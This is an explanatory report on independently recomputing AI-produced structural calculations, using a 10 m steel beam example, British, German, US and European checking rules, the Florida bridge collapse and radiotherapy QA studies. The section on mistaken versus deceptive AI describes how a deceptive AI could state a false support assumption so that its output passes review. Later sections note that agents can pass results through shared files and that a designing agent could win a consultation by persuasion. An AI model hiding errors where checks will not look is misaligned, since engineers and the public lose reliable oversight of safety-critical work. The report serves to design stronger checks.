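# Independent recomputation as a check on AI calculations in high-stakes engineering

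## What an engineering calculation is and how an AI can get it wrong

An engineering calculation is an argument, mostly in numbers, that something not yet built will be strong and stiff enough for its job. For a building, it starts with the loads the structure must carry and ends in drawings that a contractor can follow. Engineers can rarely test a full-size version first, and a wrong number can go unnoticed until the structure cracks or falls, so engineering professions want a second party to confirm important results. This report calls the party that produces the calculation the designer and the second party the checker; either may be a person, a firm or an AI. In independent recomputation, the checker works out the result again from the drawings or the requirements, without using the designer's calculation. Whether this safeguard still works when the designer is an AI depends on where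 calculations go wrong and what kind of error the AI makes.

### One beam, from loads to drawings

A steel beam spans 10 m under a floor. The floor and the beam itself weigh 15 kilonewtons for every metre of length (a kilonewton, kN, is about the weight of 100 kg), and people and furniture may add another 10 kN/m. Design codes, the published rules that a structure has to satisfy, multiply these loads by safety factors. Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* tabulates the European values for strength: 1.35 on permanent load and 1.50 on variable load. The beam must therefore carry

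w = 1.35 × 15 + 1.5 × 10 = 35.25 kN/m.

The engineer then swaps the real beam for an idealised model: a straight line of constant stiffness, an even load, and a support at each end. Assume that both ends are built in, meaning that the columns hold them so firmly that they cannot rotate. What matters for strength is the bending moment, the turning effect that bends the beam, in kilonewton-metres (kNm). In a built-in beam of length L it is largest at the ends:

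M = wL²/12 = 35.25 × 10² / 12 = 294 kNm.

This model can be solved in one line, but most structures need finite element analysis, which divides the structure into small elements joined at nodes. The program solves the equations for all the elements together as K u = f, where K is the stiffness of the assembled elements, u the unknown movements of the nodes, and f the loads on them. The beam needs only two elements, each of length l = 5 m. With both ends held, the only unknown is the sag u at the middle node. Each element resists the sag with a stiffness of 12EI/l³, where E is the stiffness of steel and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. The load at the node is wl, so (24EI/l³) u = wl. Putting u back into the element equations gives an end moment of wl²/3, which is wL²/12 again. Letting the ends rotate adds two unknowns and gives a very different answer.

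The next step is to check the beam against the code. For the sturdier classes of steel section, SteelConstruction.info's *Member design* bases the bending resistance on the plastic section modulus, a property of the cross-section's shape. Suppose the beam's plastic moment capacity, the moment at which the steel has yielded through its full depth, is 350 kNm. The 294 kNm moment on the beam is 84% of that capacity, so the design passes. The drawings then show the fabricator the beam's size and how it bolts to the columns.

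This calculation assumes that the beam's ends are "built in". If they are actually pinned, free to rotate like a hinge, the largest moment moves to mid-span and becomes wL²/8 = 441 kNm, and the beam fails.

Real joints lie between the two. New Steel Construction (2020) modelled a 9 m beam with bolted end joints that the European code would class as rigid in a braced frame. With perfectly built-in ends, the moment at each end would have been 277 kNm. With the stiffness of the real joints, it was 130 kNm, the mid-span moment rose from 139 to 286 kNm, and the beam sagged 3.4 times as far. The model left out the columns, so it is only an illustration, but applying the same proportion to the 10 m beam gives the middle row below.

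| Ends of the 10 m beam | End moment (kNm) | Mid-span moment (kNm) | Capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | 294 | 147 | 84% |
| Bolted joints, in the 9 m beam's proportion | 138 | 303 | 87% |
| Pinned | 0 | 441 | 126% |

In the middle case, the beam would still pass, but at a different point along its length and for a reason that isn't in the calculation.

### Where errors enter

An error in a load carries through the rest of the calculation, because each later stage takes the load as given. *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports*, a selection by the Institution of Civil Engineers from a confidential British scheme to which professionals report structural and fire safety problems, includes the case of an offshore lattice mast whose top failed because of problems with its connection bolts. An engineer reported a concern that the designers had allowed for wind on that part but not for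 waves. A correct analysis of the mast under wind alone would have looked complete, even with the wave load missing.

Errors in the idealised model are harder to see, because the model is a matter of judgement. The online guide SteelConstruction.info warns that analysis software often fills in support conditions by default. An engineer who leaves a "fixed" setting alone gets the beam's 294 kNm without deciding that the ends are built in. Two designers can also make different assumptions about the same structure. CROSS's *Confidential Reporting of Structural Safety newsletter No 54* describes a steel frame where the subcontractor's temporary-works designer relied on the beam ends being fixed, while the main contractor's designer assumed perfect pins and wanted cross-bracing. Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, describes a house where someone had saved time by modelling masonry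 walls as slim concrete ones. The software treated the walls as stiff beams, and nobody did a basic hand calculation. The contractor built the slab with less than half the reinforcement it needed, and it cracked.

SteelConstruction.info says that proven software will carry out the numerical analysis correctly, so designers should check their input. This advice is mostly sound, but the software is sometimes at fault. ICE's selection includes a recurring error that a building control officer noticed and investigators later traced to the design software, and CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) concerns a steel section with wrong data in a program's database. There is no basis for the same confidence in newly written code, which has to get the element equations, material behaviour, supports and solution procedure right together. *Scientific Coding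 with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) points out that a program can run without error messages and produce plausible output while computing the wrong thing. When an AI writes its own solver, the numerical solution therefore needs checking too, whereas engineers had largely been able to leave that stage to established tools.

The capacity used in a code check can be wrong as easily as the load. CROSS's *Report 1224* describes an assessment in which the calculation treated panels made of RAAC, a weak, aerated concrete, as normal structural concrete. The beam's capacity of 350 kNm also depends on something stopping its compressed side from buckling sideways. A floor slab can do that for the top, but near a built-in end the compressed side is the bottom. CROSS's *Overestimation of lateral torsional buckling restraints* (2025) discusses similar doubts about restraint in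 a temporary structure. The example here assumes that the restraint is adequate.

Errors in the drawings can still undo a correct calculation. In another of ICE's cases, drawings generated from a 3D model omitted several columns of an eight-storey building, and the omission passed through to construction. For the 10 m beam, the danger is in the joint. CROSS's *Errors in steelwork connection design risk unsafe beam sagging moments* (2025) reports a connection that was meant to hold a beam's end rigid but joined the beam to the column's web, the plate between its two flanges. If a joint like that rotates, the moment shifts to mid-span, and the beam moves towards the case in the bottom row of the table.

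### Reading, redoing and testing

Review means reading someone else's calculation for errors without redoing it. It is quick, and a good reviewer will question the assumptions as well as the arithmetic, but the reviewer starts from the designer's framing of the problem. Even a simple error can survive many readings. In a worked example in Infoacier's *Steel Buildings in Europe*, the bending moment diagram for a 9 m beam gives 456.6 kNm, but the calculation printed beneath it gives 465.6 kNm. Multiplying out the terms confirms the second figure. The misprint is harmless, at about 2%, and anyone who redoes the calculation will find it in a minute.

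Recomputation takes more work and depends on where the checker starts. In a case from CROSS's *Report 1210 & 1228*, an unqualified designer had produced more than 40 pages of computer output for some garden-height retaining walls. A chartered engineer reviewed the drawings and calculations and concluded that the walls could overturn because the designer had got the bending moment wrong. But a checker can only recompute what somebody has drawn. CROSS's *Execution not matching design assumptions* describes paired beams carrying a column. Building control and an independent third party had both reviewed the design before construction, and the design was fine, but nobody had yet detailed the connection. As built, the connection loaded the beams' inner edges instead of their webs, and the beams began to rotate.

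In a physical test, someone loads a real beam or joint and measures what happens instead of calculating it. The European basis-of-design standard, EN 1990, covers design assisted by testing in part of a chapter, according to the contents list shown by the Joint Research Centre (2011). A test can settle a question that a second calculation would leave open, such as how stiff a bolted joint really is. New Steel Construction mentions a design method for frames whose justification used joint stiffness measured this way. A test reveals little about loads that weren't applied to the specimen, and few projects can afford to test every beam.

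### What AI systems now do in structural analysis

The AI systems are mostly language models, which are trained to produce text and code, and agents, which are language models given tools to run programs and act over many steps. *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers, lists current uses that include finding the relevant codes and helping to create finite element models and design structural elements.

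Research systems go much further. Hamdi and colleagues tested models that write finite element code from a specification, for tasks such as plate bending and structural vibration. The best model succeeded in 87% of single attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that turn a written description of a building frame into a model for SAP2000, a commercial analysis program. Separate agents place the nodes, girders, slabs, columns, supports and loads, which engineers otherwise enter largely by hand.

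Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, describe a system that goes from a request in ordinary language to analysis, code check, drawings and report. When a design breaks a limit, the system returns the size of the violation to the language model, which tries again, up to ten times. Luo and colleagues consider misread parameters a typical language-model error, such as taking the span for the total length or getting the direction of a load wrong, so the system shows the user a picture of the structural model before solving it. The picture matters because the automatic check on supports requires only that at least one movement be fixed, and the 10 m beam would pass with either built-in ends or pins.

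A common precaution is to have conventional software do the arithmetic instead of the language model. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a component fails. Language models set up the problem, choose the method and write the code, but a conventional solver computes every number. The model then cannot invent a result, but it can still misread how the component is supported, and the solver will return an accurate answer to the wrong problem. The system therefore also asks a person to confirm key decisions.

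### Mistaken AI and deceptive AI

An AI may produce the same wrong number by mistake or through deception, but only a deceptive AI shapes its output so that the wrong number passes the check.

Ordinary mistakes are often easy to notice. In a trial published in STRUCTURE magazine, GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, made three separate attempts at each of five structures, working from sketches. It read the sketches correctly, picked textbook methods, and wrote and ran its own programs, but its answers were often wrong, sometimes on a problem that it had solved on another attempt. This inconsistency helps a checker, because two runs that disagree cannot both be right. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an older, smaller model was asked for a complete frame, every program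 it wrote crashed, which is about the safest way to fail. More worrying errors appeared only after the researchers had repaired the syntax by hand, including a frame whose bays shared no nodes and so did not connect.

For errors like these, it is useful to measure how many a check catches. If it catches 90 of every 100 mistakes that an AI tends to make, about 10 get through, and an engineer can decide whether that is good enough. The same figure is of little use against a deceptive AI, which would choose an error that the check misses.

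Suppose that an AI forgets the safety factors on the 10 m beam. It designs for 25 kN/m and gets 208 kNm, and a checker who recalculates the loads will find the error immediately. A deceptive AI that is trying to get the same beam accepted with pinned joints can instead state that the ends are built in, correctly compute 294 kNm on that assumption, and attach the output. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find no error, and a second program given the same model will agree to the last digit. To get the correct 441 kNm, a checker has to look at the joint on the drawings and work out whether it can stop the end of the beam from rotating. A mistaken AI may make the same false assumption by accident, but it is no more likely to make it where nobody will look.

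Keeping secret which beams the checker will recompute may help a lot against a deceptive AI, but the secrecy adds nothing against a mistaken one, because its errors do not depend on what it knows about the check.

One experiment comes close to isolating the difference between checking with a physics engine and checking with a language model, though it does not separate deception from honest error. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes to a building design and a physics engine alone determines whether they are accepted. The engine is a fixed program that computes the structure's response and compares it with building-code limits. When the researchers replaced the engine with a language model and left the rest unchanged, 58% of the designs it accepted violated the code. Nothing suggests that the proposing model was trying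 to deceive; the model checking its designs was unreliable. Persuasive text has no effect on a physics engine, but the engine checks only the structure it is given. In this experiment it always received the building's true overall geometry, even when the proposing model had worked from photographs. A checker in practice has no such guarantee, and an engine will pass the 10 m beam if the input describes its ends as built-in.

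A result can also match the check better than it matches reality without any intent to deceive. The system of Jiang and colleagues searches for the smallest column size that passes the engine's check, which probably leaves little margin. With one of the four language models they tried, 91% of the designs passed that check, and 61% passed a simulation using recorded earthquake motions that the search had no access to.

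## Checks by a separate team

Rules that require an independent check differ on how separate the checker must be from the designer and how much of the designer's work the checker may see. Some allow a colleague to check the work by reading the original calculation, while others require a different firm to build its own model of the structure without seeing the designer's figures. The British standard for road bridges covers both points in detail.

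### The British rule for highway structures

National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (CG 300, 2025) covers bridges, retaining walls, gantries and similar structures on British motorways and trunk roads. The clause numbers below are from version 0.2.1, of February 2025, which a later version has replaced. The Standards for Highways website lists CG 300 among the documents amended to match a new edition of National Highways' *Manual of Contract Documents for Highway Works* (MCHW), published on 30 September 2025. The website links the change in CG 300 to the manual's part on minor structures, such as lighting columns and noise barriers, so the rules on checking have probably changed little.

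The system goes back to four steel bridges that failed during erection between 1969 and 1971: over the Danube in Vienna, at Milford Haven in Wales, over the Yarra in Melbourne and at Koblenz in Germany. The Melbourne collapse alone killed 35 people. The British government set up a committee of inquiry under the physicist Alec Merrison, and CG 300 lists three changes that the transport ministry made as a result. The ministry would go on examining design criteria and methods, but not computations. It would require a certificate of an independent check of the design and the computations. For all but minor structures, designers would also need approval of the type of bridge, the materials and the methods of analysis before proceeding. An older edition of the standard lists a companion document, BE 1/74, on independent checks of erection proposals and temporary works.

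CG 300 now sorts structures into four categories according to the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the cost over the structure's life. Category 0 includes single spans under 5 m and retaining walls up to 2.5 m high. Category 1 extends these limits to 20 m and 7 m. Structures in both must follow the published standards with no departures. A structure is in category 3 if it is complex enough to need sophisticated analysis or has any one of a list of features, such as a span over 50 m, a suspension system, post-tensioned concrete, a novel design, or critical parts that are hidden or hard to inspect. All other structures are in category 2. The technical approval authority, which agrees proposals on behalf of the road's owner, can move a structure to a higher or lower category.

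Under clause 2.67, another engineer from the design team can carry out the check for categories 0 and 1. Category 2 needs a check team independent of the design team, though both may belong to the same firm. For category 3, the check team must come from a separate organisation, which the designer proposes and the authority must agree to based on its experience and competence. The Irish counterpart, Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *Technical Acceptance of Road Structures on Motorways and Other National Roads* (2025), also requires a category 3 checker to have its own professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims for bad advice.

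Clause 2.74 requires the checker's models and analysis to be independent of the designer's and bars the two sides from exchanging calculation sheets or similar work. As worded, it applies in every category. Higher categories require more separation between designer and checker, from a colleague at the next desk to another firm, but even the colleague has to do the analysis afresh. The check is therefore an independent recomputation rather than a review, which would be much cheaper.

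Clause 2.74.1 still lets the two sides consult each other during the work to ensure that their results are comparable, and they need not use the same method of analysis. Suppose that the designer of the 10 m floor beam gets an end moment of 294 kNm and the checker gets 441 kNm at mid-span. In a phone call, they could quickly find that one assumed built-in ends and the other pinned ends, and both could then look at the joint. But a checker who hears that the ends are built in might also just change the supports in the model, get 294 kNm and report agreement. The clause does not require the checker to record the first answer before the call, which would be an easy precaution.

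A shared mistake can get in even earlier, through the approval in principle (AIP), which records the agreed basis of the design, including the methods of analysis. The checker must agree to the AIP before it goes to the authority, and must then follow it in the check. This lets the two teams argue about assumptions while they are still easy to change, but it also means that a wrong assumption in the AIP binds both teams. If an AIP recorded that the beam's ends were built in, two fully separate analyses that followed it would both give 294 kNm. Two other duties address this problem. Under clause 2.70 the checker confirms that the drawings match the calculations, and under clause 2.71 the checker reports anything in the AIP that needs to change.

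If the designer and the checker cannot settle a disagreement, they must immediately notify the authority, whose listed tasks include resolving it. Construction cannot start until the authority has accepted the design and check certificates. However, the authority does not redo the calculations. Calculations and detailed drawings are not part of the AIP submission, and the authority will not review them if they are sent. Bristol City Council also uses CG 300, but its *Structures Technical Approval Guidance* requires developers to submit a full set of calculations. The council reads these at a high level to see that they follow the proposed codes and methods. It states that it does not check them, so its acceptance is not a third check on the numbers.

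### Nuclear plants, German buildings and the Eurocode

Criterion III of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the US regulation on quality assurance for nuclear power plants, requires someone to verify the design of any structure or system with a safety function. It gives three examples of how to do so: a design review, a calculation by an alternate or simplified method, and a test programme. The people who verify the design must not be those who produced it, but they may work for the same organisation.

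A design review can therefore satisfy Criterion III without anybody recalculating anything. An alternate calculation is a stronger check, but how much stronger depends on its assumptions. For the 10 m beam, an engineer who simplifies by treating the ends as pinned gets 441 kNm and stops the design, while one who puts the same built-in ends into a different formula confirms the design. If a test replaces the other checks, Criterion III requires testing a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. For the beam, such a test would show how the joint behaves.

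Germany relies on checking engineers (*Prüfingenieure*), whom state governments recognise after long experience and an examination of competence. The model building code, which the German states adapt, generally requires them to check the stability calculation for a building with an occupied floor more than 7 m above the ground, and for smaller structures that meet certain criteria. The checking engineer must have had no part in the design. Unlike a British checker, the engineer receives the designer's whole calculation along with the drawings, and has to judge whether it is complete and correct. Checking engineers commonly run their own comparison calculations on the important parts, but they can see the designer's calculation while they do so.

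This looks like weak separation by the standard of CG 300, but it is stronger in another respect. A statutory scale sets the German engineer's fee, mostly by the value and difficulty of the building, and discounts are not allowed, so a checker cannot win work by offering to check less for a lower fee. In many states the building authority also picks the engineer, so the designer and the client cannot choose their own checker.

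The European standard EN 1990 has a simpler scheme, with three design supervision levels, in an informative annex that countries can decide whether to use. At level 1, the designers check their own work. At level 2, other people in the same organisation check it under the organisation's procedures. Level 3 requires a different organisation, and the annex recommends it for structures whose failure would have the most serious consequences, such as a grandstand or a concert hall. An ordinary office building would normally come under level 2. The annex does not specify what the checker should receive or whether they should recalculate anything. The second generation of the standard, from 2023, keeps three levels but calls them design check levels.

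The same annex also offers a way to add safety without another team, by multiplying the loads by 1.1 for structures in the highest class. It recommends better supervision in preference to this factor, and the beam shows why. Ten per cent more load raises the end moment from 294 to 323 kNm, still below the capacity of 350 kNm, so the design passes and the 50% error over the supports goes unnoticed.

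| Rule | What triggers the check | Who may check | What the checker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 300, categories 0 and 1 | Small standard structures, such as single spans under 20 m | Another engineer, possibly from the design team | Drawings and, usually from category 1 up, the AIP; no calculation sheets |
| CG 300, category 2 | Structures outside the other categories | A separate team, possibly in the same firm | AIP and drawings; no calculation sheets |
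| CG 300, category 3 | Complex structures, or any span over 50 m | A separate firm that the authority has agreed to | AIP and drawings; no calculation sheets |
| US nuclear, Criterion III | Designs with a safety function | Anyone but the original designers, possibly in the same organisation | Not specified |
| German checking engineer | Taller buildings, and others that meet set criteria | A state-recognised engineer with no part in the design | Drawings and the full calculation |
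| EN 1990, level 3 | Gravest consequences of failure | A different organisation | Not specified |

None of these rules is the strictest on every count. CG 300 separates the calculations most clearly but lets the designer propose the checker. The German system best protects the checker from commercial pressure but also exposes the checker most to the designer's way of thinking. When the designer is an AI, this exposure is probably a bigger worry than commercial pressure, because an AI can produce a long, fluent and internally consistent calculation for almost any set of assumptions.

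### A separate firm that checked the wrong stage

On 15 March 2018 a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto a busy road near Miami and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the load on a joint at the north end of the main span and overestimated the joint's strength. A separate firm, Louis Berger, had carried out an independent peer review but not found the errors. The NTSB named the inadequate review as a contributing cause.

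The bridge was a concrete truss, with diagonals connecting a walkway deck to a roof. A second, shorter span was to continue from the north end, but the contractor moved the main span into place first. Without the second span, the last diagonal pushed outward along the deck at the end of the main span with nothing beyond it, and only the joint's reinforcement and friction could hold it. Louis Berger had analysed the completed bridge but not the construction stages, and it had not checked the joints where the diagonals met the deck. Cracks appeared at the north joint, which gave way five days after the move.

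The review was formally independent of the designer. Florida's design manual already described peer review of complex bridges as an independent verification that uses different programs and processes from the designer's and goes beyond checking the designer's plans and calculations. Louis Berger was a separate company and built its own computer model. The problem was the scope of the review. Louis Berger's engineer told investigators that he had originally suggested analysing the joints and the construction stages, but that his firm had not agreed a budget and time for this with the designer, which was also paying for the review. Louis Berger also lacked the state qualification for reviewing a bridge of this type. The NTSB later recommended that Florida require peer reviewers of such bridges to verify the calculations for the forces at all the joints.

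CG 300 has several clauses relevant to this kind of failure. Designers must declare any construction assumptions that matter to the design. If the erection procedure would leave the completed structure with different stresses from those in the design, the authority must accept an addendum or new certificates before erection begins. These clauses help only if someone does the calculations for the partly built structure, which costs money.

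A floor beam also has construction stages. The hardened slab keeps the top of the 10 m beam from buckling sideways, but before the slab hardens, the beam may be carrying wet concrete with little or no sideways support. A checker who analyses only the finished floor will miss this, however independent the analysis is.

### Starting from the drawings

The Florida reviewer left a question out. A checker who covers every question can still accept a wrong answer that was already in the starting material, as the 10 m beam example shows.

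Suppose an AI has designed the beam with built-in ends, and the drawings show a common joint called a fin plate. This is a vertical steel plate welded to the column and attached to the beam's web by four bolts in a line. The beam's flanges, the thick plates along its top and bottom, stop short of the column. A checker who has the drawings, the loads and the design code, but not the AI's calculation, must first decide how to model the ends.

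In a built-in beam, the end moment reaches the column mostly as a pull in the top flange and an equal push in the bottom one. If the beam is 450 mm deep, a moment of 294 kNm needs a pull and a push of about

294 / 0.45 ≈ 650 kN.

The drawings show nothing at the flanges that could carry this. That leaves the four bolts. If they are 20 mm bolts of a common strength, each can resist about 94 kN in shear. At a spacing of 70 mm, they sit 35 and 105 mm above and below the middle of the group, and the largest moment they can resist, when the outer bolts reach their limit, is

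94 × 2 × (35² + 105²) / 105 ≈ 22,000 kN·mm = 22 kNm.

That is less than a tenth of what the design needs, even if the bolts carried none of the floor's weight. The four bolts can take 376 kN, more than the 176 kN that is half the load on the beam, so the joint is suitable for a beam with pinned ends. The checker therefore models the ends as pinned, calculates a moment of 441 kNm at mid-span and rejects the beam.

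A second checker who instead starts from the AI's analysis model will find two supports marked "fixed" and get 294 kNm with any program, even after recalculating the load. Nothing in the file shows whether the joint can prevent rotation, as a fixed support must.

Where the checker starts therefore matters more than the amount of separation. An engineer from the same office who works from the joint drawing will find the error, which a firm on another continent will miss if it works from the model file. Under CG 300, a checker could find it either by building a new model from the drawings or by comparing the drawings with the agreed assumptions under clause 2.70. The comparison is quicker and would probably be enough here, but it depends on the checker noticing that "built in" is an assumption about the bolts and plates.

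The joint drawing may not exist yet. On many steel buildings, the fabricator designs the connections after the main design is complete, using forces supplied by the designer. A checker who checks a beam before its joints are drawn should give two answers, one for built-in ends and one for pinned ends, and should withhold approval until somebody has drawn a joint that matches one of them. To address the general problem, CG 300 requires a single organisation to be responsible for the design of the whole structure, including the places where one party's work meets another's. If one AI agent designs beams and another designs connections, someone must take the same responsibility for their combined work.

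### Separating AI agents

Some of this is easier to arrange with AI agents than with people. An agent's context is the text and files that the model has in front of it while it works. A fresh copy of a model knows nothing about what another copy did an hour earlier unless somebody passes it on, whereas two colleagues in an office have lunch together. A firm could in principle apply clause 2.74 to agents more strictly than it could ever apply it to its staff. (Two copies of one model may still misread the same drawing in the same way, a problem that a separate context does not touch.)

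In a separate context, the checking agent starts with the drawings, the client's requirements and the design code, but without the designing agent's conversation, notes or model file. The designing agent's assumptions are most likely to reach the checker through the hand-over. A coordinating agent that shares out the work may well write an instruction such as "check this 10 m beam with built-in ends", which then contains the error, even if no agent intends to deceive. A fixed program can avoid this by copying over the original documents with the same standard instruction for every beam. The instruction should also set out the scope, including construction stages, and the designing agent should have no say in it. Checking extra stages costs little when the checker is software, so the reason for the thin review in Florida would be weaker.

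The checking agent should also not see the first result. An agent that knows the expected moment is 294 kNm may choose support conditions that produce it, as a human checker might. Smaller hints, such as a request to "confirm" that the beam passes, can have the same effect. Both agents should record their answers before anyone compares them, and a short program can then make the comparison.

That program needs to compare the loads and supports that each agent assumed, as well as the final moments. Suppose the checking agent correctly takes the ends as pinned but forgets the safety factors on the load. It gets 25 × 10² / 8 = 313 kNm, within 7% of the designer's 294 kNm, and both figures are below the capacity of 350 kNm. With a tolerance of 10%, a program that compared only the moments would report agreement and miss both agents' errors, which a comparison of their assumptions would expose.

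Shared messages are harder to rule out, because agents can pass information through anything they can both read or write, such as a project folder, a log or a memory file. A checking agent that finds the earlier results in a shared folder may well open them, so it should run in a workspace that holds only its own inputs. The drawings can still pass information between the two agents, and if the designing AI produced them, they reflect its view of the structure. For example, a note beside the joint that reads "moment connection" is the designer's opinion. The checking agent should judge the joint from its bolts, plates and welds, and treat any disagreement with the note as a finding.

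CG 300's permission to consult is the part that transfers least well to AI agents. Engineers who compare results along the way can save weeks of wasted work, and each has a professional reason to resist a bad explanation. Two agents may agree only because one wrote more persuasively, and a deceptive designing agent could exploit this. Agents also gain less from comparing results early, since a full recalculation may take them minutes. If the checking agent needs something that is missing from the drawings, it can ask a person, who answers from the project documents or has the drawings corrected for everyone. When the recorded answers differ, an engineer with the drawings open should decide, taking the role that CG 300 gives to the approval authority; for the 10 m beam, this would mean looking at four bolts.

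## How many errors a second calculation catches

The rules on independent checking cover who checks and what they receive, but set no target for how many errors a check should catch. Few people have measured how many errors are caught, because that requires knowing which designs are wrong without relying on the check itself, and for most structures nobody knows. The best figures come from radiation treatment for cancer, where a hospital can aim the beam at a dummy and measure the dose it receives.

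A check's sensitivity is the share of bad results that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good results that it passes. Both are needed to judge a check, because one that flagged every result would have a sensitivity of 100% but would not distinguish good results from bad ones.

### Radiotherapy plans tested on a dummy

In radiotherapy, a machine directs X-rays at a tumour from several angles while small metal leaves reshape the beam. A planning program calculates the dose that each part of the body will receive, using a description of how the machine's beam behaves, called a beam model. Hospital staff set up the beam model once and use it for every patient, so a mistake in it can affect every plan, much as a wrong default support affects every floor beam that an engineer models.

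When staff calculated doses by hand, a second person repeated the calculation. Computers have since taken over, and *Verification of monitor unit calculations*, guidance from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), notes that the second calculation often uses a simpler method than the first, so the two can no longer be expected to match exactly. For newer treatments, in which the beam changes shape during delivery, hospitals added a physical check. Staff run the plan on a detector before the patient arrives and compare the reading with the calculated dose.

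IROC, an American organisation that audits hospitals taking part in clinical trials, finds out which plans are really wrong by sending hospitals a dummy head and neck, called a phantom, which they plan for and irradiate as if it were a patient. According to *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials*, the phantom passes if the delivered dose is within 7% of the plan and its position within 4 mm. A plan that fails is therefore badly wrong. Of 1,139 irradiations between 2001 and 2011, 82% passed, and only 69% would have passed with a dose limit of 5%.

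*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, a 2018 paper by the medical physicist Stephen Kry, used 337 phantom results to compare hospitals' own detector measurements with recalculations by IROC. IROC started from the hospital's plan files but used a different program and a generic beam model for that class of machine. Of the 18 phantoms that failed, the hospitals' measurements had flagged one, a sensitivity of 6%, and the recalculation flagged 13, or 72%. The recalculation had a lower specificity, meaning it also flagged more good plans.

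With only 18 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 88% for the recalculation and from about 1% to 26% for the measurements. The difference between the two checks is well supported, but the 72% figure is imprecise. Kry also compared the checks across all tolerances, where a tolerance is the largest difference that a checker accepts as agreement. Each check's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen bad plan as worse than a randomly chosen good one. Recalculation scored 0.79 and measurement scored 0.60, while guessing would score 0.50.

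The journal version by Kry and colleagues, *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (2019), covers 339 results and again reports that recalculation was 12 times as sensitive as measurement. Neither check was good at identifying phantoms with poor but passing results.

The second calculation probably did better than the measurement because many of the failures began as calculation errors, and it had its own beam model and so did not repeat them. A related study, *Dose calculation errors as a component of failing IROC lung and spine phantom irradiations*, supports this explanation. IROC's recalculation came closer to the measured dose than the hospital's own calculation for 47% of all the spine phantoms and 93% of those that failed.

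Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT Quality Assurance* (2021) objects that Kry and colleagues' comparison pooled single-point readings with much better detector arrays and counted measurements as passes under a tolerance now widely considered too loose. Sun Nuclear sells detectors, so it has a commercial interest in measurement, but its point about tolerance has other support. Barnes's *A pathway away from measurement-based patient-specific QA* (2025) favours moving away from routine measurement, yet cites two studies in which measurements with suitable tolerances detected errors that mattered to patients.

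Barnes also describes a blind test in which 17 centres measured 12 plans each, some with planted errors. Seven of the centres passed a total of 17 plans that would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5%. The 6% sensitivity is therefore best read as a measure of how hospitals were using their detectors, and a well-run measurement can probably detect a much larger share of errors.

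Recalculation also misses errors in carrying out a plan, whatever tolerance is used. Sun Nuclear describes a patient who died after the leaf positions failed to transfer to the treatment machine, which left the beam wide open. Recalculating the plan would not have revealed the error, because the error was not in the plan. Kry and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect errors in delivery. For a building, the equivalent is a joint that the fabricator makes differently from the drawing.

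### Where to set the tolerance

In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation for head and neck treatment*, Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023) took 30 treatment plans from their hospital and made 30 altered versions with deliberate errors, such as wrong tissue densities, the wrong beam energy or a slightly distorted beam model. They recalculated all 60 plans with a second program and compared the doses in two ways. The first method flagged a plan if any of several measures of the dose to the tumour differed by more than 1.5%. The second, gamma analysis, counted the points in the body where the two doses matched, allowing for a 2% difference in dose and a 2 mm shift in position.

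| Check | Altered plans caught, of 30 | Good plans flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, comparing tumour dose | 26 | 9 |
| Recalculation, comparing point by point | 14 | 1 |
| Measurement on a detector | 23 | 9 |

The top two rows use the same recalculated doses, so nearly half of what the check caught depended on how the two sets of doses were compared. The figures are also somewhat too favorable, because Wegener and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the plans they were testing. On seven new altered plans, the same three checks caught six, two and four.

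The nine false alarms in the top row point to a serious problem when few plans are wrong. If 1 plan in 100 is wrong and a hospital checks 10,000 plans, the check would flag about 87 of the 100 bad plans, but also 2,970 of the 9,900 good ones, so 97% of its alarms would be false. Staff who see so many false alarms every day will loosen the tolerance or stop taking the alarms seriously. In two British surveys that Barnes cites, 36% and 23% of respondents had never changed a plan because of a measurement.

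In *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient-specific quality assurance*, Hoffmann, Linaa and Møller (2025) recalculated the radiation doses in 100 patients' treatment plans to find the tightest tolerance that would flag no more than about a tenth of them. They had to accept differences of up to 4.5% in the average dose to the tumour when they used a conventional program with a generic beam model, but could set the limit at 1% when they used a program that simulates individual particles, with a beam model fitted to their own machines. The plans had no known errors, so the experiment did not measure how many mistakes either program would catch. It does show that a crude second calculation is a weak check, because its own inaccuracy forces the checker to ignore small differences.

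The 10 m floor beam has the same difficulty. If the designer leaves out a ceiling that weighs 1 kN/m, the end moment comes to 282.5 kNm instead of 294 kNm, which is 4% too low. A checker using a rough method with a 10% tolerance will accept that, but one who applies the same formula to the right loads can set the tolerance at 1% and will find the missing ceiling.

An alarm can also be hard to resolve. *Stereotactic body radiotherapy to the left lung in right lateral decubitus*, a case report, describes a plan for which the two programs' average tumour doses differed by more than 5%. Staff attributed the difference to how the programs handled tissue density and the leaves that shape the beam. They measured the plan on a flat detector, and it passed, with 98.6% of points agreeing. The alarm was probably false, but the measurement could not confirm this because the detector does not reproduce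 the lung's density. Wegener and colleagues point out that density errors disappear when staff copy a plan onto a test device.

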